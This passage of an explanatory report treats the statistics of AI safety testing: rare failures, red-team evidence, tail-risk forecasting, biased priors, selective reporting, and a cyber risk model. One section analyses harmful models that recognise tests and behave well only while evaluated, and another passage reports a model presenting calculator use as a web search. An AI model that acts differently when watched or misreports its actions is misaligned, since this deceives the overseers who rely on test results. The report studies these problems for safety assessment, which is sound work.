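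The conclusion that some harms are too rare to test for also depends on assumptions that a developer could change. Kaur takes 100,000 as the largest feasible number of tests. If a failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean tests couldn't halve its odds relative to a rate half as high. But OpenAI has already analysed about 1.3 million conversations in a study described below, so the practical limit may be more than ten times higher. The comparison with a rate half as high suits a developer who claims to have halved the rate of rude answers, but not one who claims that a model won't help with a biological weapon. The formula also assumes that tests are independent, although similar prompts tend to fail together.

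If markers count borderline answers as failures, the failure rate rises and fewer tests are needed, but the result then partly measures how often the system gives borderline answers.

Skilled testers can also learn much more from each attempt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, it multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.90/0.10, or 9, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Readers therefore need both rates, and developers who publish only an attack's success rate give them just one. To estimate both, testers would have to try the campaign on models known to be dangerous and on models known to be acceptable.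 Kaur says developers often build dangerous reference models, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them.

### When one failure outweighs thousands of successes

Whether a single failure is stronger evidence than any number of successes depends on what the company would accept as safe. The table below compares the claim that the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks with three alternatives, and gives the Bayes factor for each comparison after a test of 3,000 tasks. Factors above 1 support the claim.

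| Failures seen | Alternative: never fails | Alternative: 1 in a million | Alternative: 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | infinite | 50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | infinite | 50,000 | 0.89 |
| 3 | infinite | 50 million | 1.8 |

If the alternative is an agent that never fails, one failure rules it out. A more realistic alternative is an agent that fails at an acceptable rate of one in a million tasks. A single failure then still favours the claim by 50 to 1, while a clean result counts against it by 20 to 1.

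If the alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, one failure is mildly reassuring. The worse agent would fail three times on average and the better one 1.5 times, so one failure fits the better agent more closely. Kaur calculates that, when one rate is double the other, seeing no failures in n tasks is stronger evidence than seeing one if the higher rate is above about 0.69/n. For 3,000 tasks, that is about 1 in 4,300.

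Kaur's main example of this reversal is easy to misread. With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result has 1.4 times the weight of a single failure, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor). But at that rate both results favour the safer model, a clean result by about 14 to 1 and a single failure by about 7 to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean result would outweigh a failure that favoured the less safe model.

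Someone also needs to read a flagged output before treating it as a failure, because the flag may be wrong. Suppose an automated marker wrongly flags 1 safe output in 10,000. An agent that never fails would have a 0.22 chance of producing exactly one flag in 3,000 tasks. The harmful agent would have only a 0.12 chance, because it would usually produce more. A single unchecked flag would therefore count slightly against the claim that the agent is harmful.

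The asymmetry is strongest when the question is whether a model can do something. One confirmed success shows that it can, but failed attempts may only show that the testers used poor methods. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in an early test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

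### Tests that don't match real use

Weak testing of this kind lowers the failure rate in the tests. If an attacker would get harmful behaviour from the agent in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, but the company's testers manage it in only 1 of every 10,000, then 3,000 clean tests shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 1.35 instead of 20. The same happens if the agent fails only in a type of work that is ten times rarer in the tests than in real use. Running ten times as many tests would make up for either problem, but a company rarely knows the right multiple. If the tests contain none of the work that causes failures, running more of them will not help.

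Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they were never meant to. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

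OpenAI has tried to make its tests closer to real use by drawing them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the rates measured after release, but they used an improvement to the method that they had made after the model came out.

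OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction of misbehaviour rates across several GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts covering only such content. However, Williams and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst case, they predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2.

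A risk assessor could use these errors directly. If a company's past predictions have sometimes been 21 times too low, a predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 can't rule out a true rate of 1 in 1,000. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that misbehaved at that rate while handling a million tasks a day would cause five incidents daily.

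### Models that recognise tests

In the earlier example, a clean result became much weaker evidence once the harmful agent had an even chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. If that chance is d instead of one half, the Bayes factor of a clean result is

d + (1 − d)(1 − r)ⁿ.

Running more tests shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change d, so a clean result can never count more than 1/d to 1 against the claim.

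| d | Weight of 3,000 clean tasks | Limit with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | none |
| 0.01 | 17 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |

The 12 trillion to 1 in the first table is therefore unrealistic, because no assessor could be that sure that d is zero. If d is 0.5, the limit keeps even the engineer's probability of 0.02 above the release threshold, because test results can at most halve her odds, which gives a probability of 0.0101. The evaluator could reach the threshold only if d were below about 0.09, and the critic only if it were below about 0.015.

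This limit applies when the agent recognises either all of the test tasks or none of them. Suppose instead that it has an independent 80% chance of recognising each task, and fails at its usual rate on the others. Its failure rate in the test is then a fifth of its real rate, so 15,000 tasks provide as much evidence as 3,000 would if it recognised none. But the tasks in a test often look alike, so an agent that recognises one will probably recognise many others.

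There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They report a score that equals the chance of ranking a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89:

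| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Because the newest model from each company did best, later models may well score higher. The problem has already affected at least one safety assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

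Tests based on real conversations seem much harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost 100% of the tasks in traditional evaluations. These figures come from OpenAI's study of its own method, but the difference is very large. Drawing tasks from real use therefore makes tests harder to recognise as well as more representative, although the conversations may contain few opportunities for serious harm.

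None of these measurements estimates d. They show that models can recognise tests when asked, provided they answer honestly. A model may recognise every test without behaving any differently. Estimating d would require knowing how harmful models behave when they recognise a test, and researchers have few confirmed examples to study.

For now, d has to come from expert judgement, so experts can disagree about the weight of a test as well as about the prior. Suppose the engineer puts d at 0.01 and the critic puts it at 0.5. After the same 3,000 clean tasks, the engineer's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0012, but the critic's falls only from 0.40 to 0.26. The critic's odds were about 33 times the engineer's before the test and are about 290 times as high after it. A company that wants to combine their views should therefore ask each of them for d before running the test.

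### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

So far, each test has counted only as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

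They then use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the worst request will be after release. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the score of the riskiest request in n, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

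The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose a test suggests that the riskiest request in 100 has a probability p of 0.0001 of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln p by a quarter. If this trend continues, −ln p is 5.18 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 2.91 for the riskiest in a million, which corresponds to a p of 0.054. The company could then expect at least one request on the first day to have about a 1 in 18 chance of producing harm, even if its test never produced a harmful answer.

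Harm can also come from many requests that each have a tiny risk. If each of a million requests had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk.

They tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

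The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the test requests came from the same source as the requests used to represent real use. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones don't work. The line is also based on only ten scores, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast a lot.

In a follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts labelled as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, a more worrying pattern than in the earlier study.

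Errors in these forecasts have several sources. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, at least when it uses only ten of them. If the true relationship curves away from the straight line used to make the forecast, the error can go in either direction. And if the test lacks a rare kind of request that customers do send, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of a type that nearly always makes the agent fail. A test of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none of them, but if customers sent a million tasks on the first day, about 100 would be of this type. The scores on the other tasks may be no help in predicting these failures. Because the errors differ from model to model, a company can't simply multiply every forecast by the same safety margin.

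Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, and lowered the worst-case risk. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the test tasks were artificial. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained to improve its risk score may do so without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements that weren't used in training.

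*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describe more efficient ways to estimate the very small probabilities that go into these forecasts, which could make the forecasts more precise or reduce the computing they need. Neither paper's methods would help with kinds of requests that the test doesn't include.

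Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. They run a set of random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers. However, the probabilities apply to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use. A company could use the method to compare how prone two models are to a behaviour under the same conditions, but not to get the failure rate it needs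 for a release decision.

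## How can a biased prior be kept from deciding the answer?

A weak test leaves the posterior close to the prior, so any bias in the prior carries over. Suppose the claim is that the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the engineer's probability for this claim falls only from 0.02 to 0.015, and the critic's from 0.40 to 0.33. With a release threshold of 0.05, a company that relied on the engineer would release the agent and one that relied on the critic would not, and the test would not change either decision.

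An assessor who can't run a stronger test can correct the prior using the expert's past errors, give it less weight, report how much the decision depends on it, or keep only the part that evidence supports. These methods assume that the tests are run and reported honestly. An expert with a stake in the answer may also influence which tests the company runs and publishes, and that problem needs different remedies.

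### Correcting for past errors

Recalibration adjusts an expert's new probabilities according to how wrong the old ones were. In the simplest version, the assessor multiplies the stated odds by a constant. For example, if a developer puts the probability of harm at 0.02 and its past odds of harm were five times too low, the stated odds of 0.0204 become 0.102, which gives a corrected probability of about 0.09. If the claim is again that the system fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks, then 3,000 tasks without a failure reduce the corrected probability to 0.0050, compared with 0.0010 without the correction.

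A more general version is

corrected log-odds = a + m × stated log-odds.

The constant a corrects a bias in one direction, and a value of m below 1 corrects overconfidence. For the developer above, a = ln 5 and m = 1. For an expert whose log-odds are always twice as far from zero as they should be, a = 0 and m = 0.5, which changes a probability of 0.02 to 0.125 but leaves 0.50 unchanged.

Estimating these numbers takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes. If a developer gave a probability of 0.02 on 50 occasions and the event happened five times, its odds were about 5.4 times too low. But chance could explain much of that gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the correction runs from 1.7 to 14. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluators have no track record of forecasting what future models will be able to do, and that there may be few generations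 of models before dangerous ones arrive.

Recalibration is easier for frequent events. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used it to forecast how often human drivers would have to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars, based on 51 months of public testing. They compared several models' forecasts with what had happened and used each model's past errors to improve its next forecast. But they warn that takeovers are a misleading measure of safety, and that judging companies by takeovers would encourage them to reduce takeovers rather than make cars safer. An AI company can similarly build up a record quickly on minor failures but not on the ones that matter most.

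An expert can also undo the correction. If the developer's staff know that the regulator will multiply their odds by five, they can report 0.004 when they want the regulator to use 0.02.

### Giving the prior less weight

Medical researchers often have to decide how much weight to give an earlier trial when they analyse a new one, because the patients may have been different. A new AI model may likewise differ from the previous one. Suppose the engineer's optimism comes from the company's last agent, which failed in 2 of 20,000 tasks. She would count those tasks as if the new agent had done them.

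A power prior discounts the old data by a fixed amount. The analyst raises the probability of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ P(new data | r) × P(old data | r)^α × initial prior,

where r is the failure rate. With α = 0.1, the old record counts as 0.2 failures in 2,000 tasks.

A mixture prior combines the expert's prior with a vague one:

prior = w × expert's prior + (1 − w) × vague prior.

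In *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026), which is about applying trial results from elsewhere to one region, w is the prior probability that the two treatment effects are related. Bayes' rule updates this weight along with everything else:

new w = w m₁ / (w m₁ + (1 − w) m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the expert's prior and the vague prior gave to the new data. If the data contradict the expert, m₁ is small and her prior loses most of its weight.

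The table shows the expected failure rate after 3,000 tasks with the new agent. The vague prior is equivalent to one failure in 1,000 imagined tasks, and the mixture starts with w = 0.5.

| Failures in 3,000 new tasks | Old record counted in full | Power prior, α = 0.1 | Mixture prior | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,000 |
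| 6 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 570 |

The power prior gives the old record the same weight whatever happens in the new test. The mixture gives it more weight if the new test has no failures (w rises to 0.73) and almost none if there are six (w falls to 0.002).

The mixture's apparent advantage depends heavily on its vague part. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) found that the effect of w is closely tied to where the vague prior is centred and how widely it spreads. Suppose the analyst tries to be neutral by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This vaguer prior gives very little probability to any particular result, so the expert's biased prior looks good by comparison and becomes harder to dislodge. After three failures, ten times the old rate, w would rise from 0.5 to 0.98 and the expected failure rate would be 1 in 3,600.

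The US Food and Drug Administration discusses both kinds of prior in a non-binding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). The agency wants companies to set and justify their priors in advance, according to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. Ji (2026) adds in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should also work out beforehand how the trial design would perform, often by simulation.

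An AI company could do the same. Suppose it tests the agent until a run of tasks without failures brings the probability of harm below 0.01. With the engineer's prior, this takes about 700 tasks, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 50% chance of passing. With the evaluator's prior the chance is 9%, and with the critic's it is 1.5%. A regulator can decide which of these error rates is acceptable without deciding which expert is right.

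### Reporting which priors would change the decision

Sensitivity analysis repeats the update with a range of priors and reports which of them would reverse the decision. When there are only two claims, one division is enough:

break-even prior odds = threshold odds / Bayes factor.

For a threshold of 0.01 and the usual 3,000 clean tasks, the prior odds at which the decision changes are 0.0101/0.0497, or 0.203, a probability of 0.17. Anyone whose prior is below that should support release. The experts then only have to agree on whether the prior is above or below 0.17.

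The company should vary its other assumptions too. The break-even prior falls quickly as d increases, where d is the chance that a harmful agent recognises the test and behaves well throughout:

| d | Highest prior that still allows release | Experts who would release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | Engineer, evaluator |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | Engineer, evaluator |
| 0.10 | 0.065 | Engineer |
| 0.50 | 0.019 | None |

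When the failure rate could take any value, the analyst can update a whole set of priors. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, did this for simulated missions of an underwater robot. As in the Beta–Binomial model, each prior is equivalent to n₀ imagined tasks, with an expected failure rate of p₀. After k failures in n real tasks, the expected rate is

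(n₀p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n).

The experts give ranges for p₀ and n₀, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest failure rates that result. Suppose the experts agree only that the failure rate (p₀) is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that their experience is worth between 1,000 and 20,000 tasks (n₀). After one failure in 3,000 tasks, the range is from 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 1,100, slightly narrower than the experts' original range. After 30 failures in 3,000 tasks, it is from 1 in 720 to 1 in 130, about seven times as wide as the original. A range that widens as data come in is a warning that the experts' beliefs were wrong.

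Sensitivity analysis can't determine which priors are reasonable. A wide enough range of priors will nearly always include one that reverses the decision, and if the company chooses the range, it can leave that prior out.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish between measuring how much a conclusion varies across priors and checking whether even the worst conclusion is acceptable. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the second approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, and the method finds, among all priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in safety.

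According to Zhao and colleagues, the reason for doing this is that a complete prior usually contains unjustified assumptions. An assessor may have grounds for being 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not for choosing a particular probability distribution across all possible rates. That choice hardly matters when there are plenty of failures, but it can decide the answer when there are few or none.

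In the simplest case, all that the assessor can justify is a probability t that the system never fails. The remaining 1 − t could be on any failure rates above zero. The aim is to show that the failure rate r is at most b. After n clean, independent tests, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of

(t + A)/(t + A + B).

Here A is the contribution of failure rates from 0 to b, and B is the contribution of rates above b. To calculate each one, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each rate r in its range by (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that rate passes all n tests, then adds the results.

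The confidence is lowest when A is small and B is large, so the worst prior puts all of the 1 − t above b. A system that fails more often is less likely to pass, so B is largest when all of it is only just above b. Then A is 0 and B is (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ, and the worst-case confidence is

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ).

For b = 1/1,000, this gives

| Prior confidence t that the agent never fails | Confidence after 3,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 0.99 |
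|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 6,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 9,200 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The evaluator in the running example is already using the worst-case prior for t = 0.9, because she assigns a probability of 0.90 to the agent never failing and 0.10 to it failing once in 1,000 tasks.

The derivation also shows that a pessimistic assumption can make an assessor overconfident. Suppose that an assessor, trying to be cautious, assumes a faulty agent would fail 1 in every 10 tasks. Such an agent would almost never pass 3,000 tests, so a clean result would make the assessor nearly certain that the agent was safe. The hardest agent to rule out is one whose failure rate is only just too high. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise warns that naive attempts at conservatism can produce overconfidence.

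Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The standard statistical method requires 275 million miles. Under the conservative method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. So the conservative method can require less testing than the standard one if there is good evidence of safety beforehand. For self-driving cars, this evidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can check thoroughly.

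*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a backup protection system was to fail in no more than 1 of 10,000 demands. Its companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor's protection software has no faults. By the formula above, this assessor needs about 37,000 clean tests to be 99% confident of meeting the target. The 70% is an illustration, and a biased assessor could still overstate their confidence. The method removes hidden assumptions from the prior, but it can't correct that overstatement.

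### When more clean tests lower confidence

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If they are positively correlated, passing one makes passing the next more likely, perhaps because all the tasks are too easy or because the marking misses failures. In the extreme case, a system passes either every test or none. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing any given task would then have a 0.999 chance of passing the whole series, however long it was.

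Salako and Zhao gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and calculated the worst-case confidence for three different priors. With each prior, this confidence rose as clean results accumulated, peaked, then fell towards zero.

Suppose an assessor is evaluating the claim that an agent fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. The assessor is 50% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 tasks and assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation. In the worst case, the whole 5% applies to an agent whose failure rate is just above the claimed limit but which passes nearly every test series.

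| Clean tasks | Worst-case confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.87 |
| 7,000 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.79 |
| 300,000 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.001 |

The first few thousand tasks without a failure mostly rule out dangerous agents that the tests can detect. Even an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure. By then, a fault in the testing is a more likely explanation for a dangerous agent's clean record than luck.

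Confidence doesn't collapse like this if the system might never fail at all. Salako and Zhao show that it then levels off at

t / (t + (1 − b)q),

where q is the probability of positive correlation. With t = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the limit is 0.91. They also found that a few failures can help in the long run, because a failure shows that the tests are able to catch one. After that, a long clean run is better evidence of safety, although the assessor needs many more tests to make up for the failure.

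Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one example, a system that can't be perfect passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system fails on no more than 4.7 in 100,000 demands. If they see a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, they can be 99% confident only that it fails on no more than 1 in 10.

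### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The simplest version of the method requires some confidence that the system never fails. That is reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but Salako and Zhao don't accept it for self-driving cars, because software based on machine learning can't be expected to be free of faults. A language model can't be expected to avoid all ordinary mistakes either. With t at zero, no amount of testing without failures would give any confidence.

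An assessor could instead state a probability that the failure rate is below some very low target, as in the self-driving example. This probability also needs evidence, which may be easier to find for the software around a model than for the model itself. If an agent can delete files only through a separate program that refuses dangerous commands, engineers can inspect and test that program. The method could then support a claim about deleted files, but not a claim about bad advice.

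The "never fails" assumption is more plausible for hidden harmful goals, since a model may not have any. But a model with such goals might also recognise tests and behave well in them, and its clean results would then be almost perfectly correlated. Independence between tests is therefore most likely to fail for hidden goals, where the "never fails" assumption fits best. The version for correlated tests can handle this, but the assessor must supply q, which is about as hard to estimate as d.

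The record also has to be about the system the company will release. If the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, earlier clean results may no longer apply. The record has to distinguish types of failure as well as count them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to overconfidence, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. An AI company could have the same problem if it counted a needless refusal the same as a deleted database.

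### Experts who choose the tests

A developer with a stake in the answer can influence the Bayes factor as well as the prior. Suppose it runs ten sets of 3,000 tasks and publishes only one, in which the agent never failed. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing any one set, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten. If readers know only that the agent passed at least one of the ten sets, the Bayes factor is 0.40 instead of 0.05. The evaluator's prior of 0.10 should then fall to 0.043, but if she doesn't know about the other sets, she will calculate 0.0055.

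A developer can also influence a decision without hiding anything. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of persuasion in which one side designs a test and must report the result honestly to a decision-maker who knows exactly how the test works. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant, and a judge who initially gives a 0.30 probability of guilt convicts if it reaches 0.50. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, which raises the conviction rate to 60%. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) notes that companies may be able to do something similar by choosing which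 tests to run on a product and which statistics to report.

The same reasoning applies to a release decision. If a regulator's prior probability that an agent is safe is s, and the regulator requires a probability of at least τ to approve it, the developer can design a test that wins approval with probability s/τ, as long as s is below τ. For s = 0.60 and τ = 0.80, the chance of approval is 75%, and more than a third of harmful agents would pass. Raising τ to 0.99 lowers the chance of approval to 60.6%, and only 1.5% of harmful agents would pass. A strict threshold therefore greatly limits this kind of persuasion, provided that the regulator knows how often harmful agents pass the test. If the regulator thinks that 1.5% pass but the true figure is 20%, the probability that an approved agent is harmful is 12% instead of 1%.

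Work that Paul Milgrom published in 1981 gives some reason for optimism about hidden test results. Suppose verified tests put the probability of harm for four developers' agents at 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, and each developer can publish its result or stay silent. If all four stayed silent, a regulator would assume the average, 0.19, so the developer with 0.01 would rather publish. The average for the other three is 0.25, so the developer with 0.05 publishes too, and the one with 0.20 then does so for the same reason. The regulator can then infer that the silent developer has the worst result.

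This argument fails if a developer might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that any developer couldn't run the test. The developer with 0.50 can now hide among those that have no result, and silence suggests a probability of only about 0.25. A developer may also have a good reason to withhold a result, for instance if publishing the details of a biological test would help attackers. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) examines a related case, in which the side that designs the test may be unable to run one. The outcome of the Kamenica–Gentzkow model can still hold if that inability is unlikely enough, but only if disclosing nothing leads to the worst decision for that side. A regulator could apply the same principle by refusing release whenever a required result is missing, but this would also penalise developers with a genuine excuse.

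Pre-registration deals with selective reporting more directly. Before testing, the developer files the tasks, their number, the marking rules and the release threshold with someone outside the company, and agrees to publish every result. The Bayes factor for a clean set is then 0.05 again. But a developer can still register an easy test, which is what the prosecutor does in the Kamenica–Gentzkow model. To prevent this, the regulator could choose some of the tasks, as in prediction evaluations, or require the developer to show how often the test catches models known to be harmful.

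Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers should also have to declare and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, they list three main assumptions:

- The developer has considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

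They would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative, so their rule could stop much current work. They would still want developers to run the tests, but not to use them as an argument for safety.

A less drastic option is to put a probability on each assumption and include it in the update. Suppose reviewers give each of the three assumptions a 0.90 probability of holding, independently of the others, and a harmful model would pass every test if any assumption failed. The chance that the tests couldn't have caught a harmful model is then 27%. Like d, this limits the weight of clean results, here to 3.7 to 1, which is below the 11 to 1 the evaluator needs to support release.

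## How are expert estimates joined to benchmark scores in risk models?

A benchmark score measures what an AI model can do, but a company deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much harm people could do with that ability. Risk models try to connect the two by splitting the path from an ability to a harm into steps and having experts estimate how a model with a given benchmark score would change each step. The research organisation SaferAI has developed a detailed method for this and tried it on cyberattacks. The danger in this case is that criminals or governments would use a model to attack others, whereas in the running example it was that an agent would do harm by itself.

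### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities for cyberattacks. The researchers kept a few that were realistic, common in the past or likely to become easier with AI.
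2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success into the stages an attacker must complete.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers don't use AI. This baseline comes mostly from records of past attacks, and a specialist reviews it.
4. Choose a benchmark as the indicator for each factor. Its tasks should resemble the factor and have a clear order of difficulty, and some should still be too hard for current models.
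5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

To check the review in step 3, Murray and colleagues gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and a reviewer who sees a finished set of numbers may still anchor on the ones that look plausible.

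Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. An attempt has three stages, and the chances of completing them are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each assuming success at the stage before, so the overall chance of success is 0.10. The experts then consider a model that can solve the middle one of five benchmark tasks. They raise the first two chances to 0.6 and 0.5 and leave the third at 0.5, which raises the overall chance to 0.15.

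| Factor | Without AI | With the model | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 17% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 37% |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 9% |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $297 million | |

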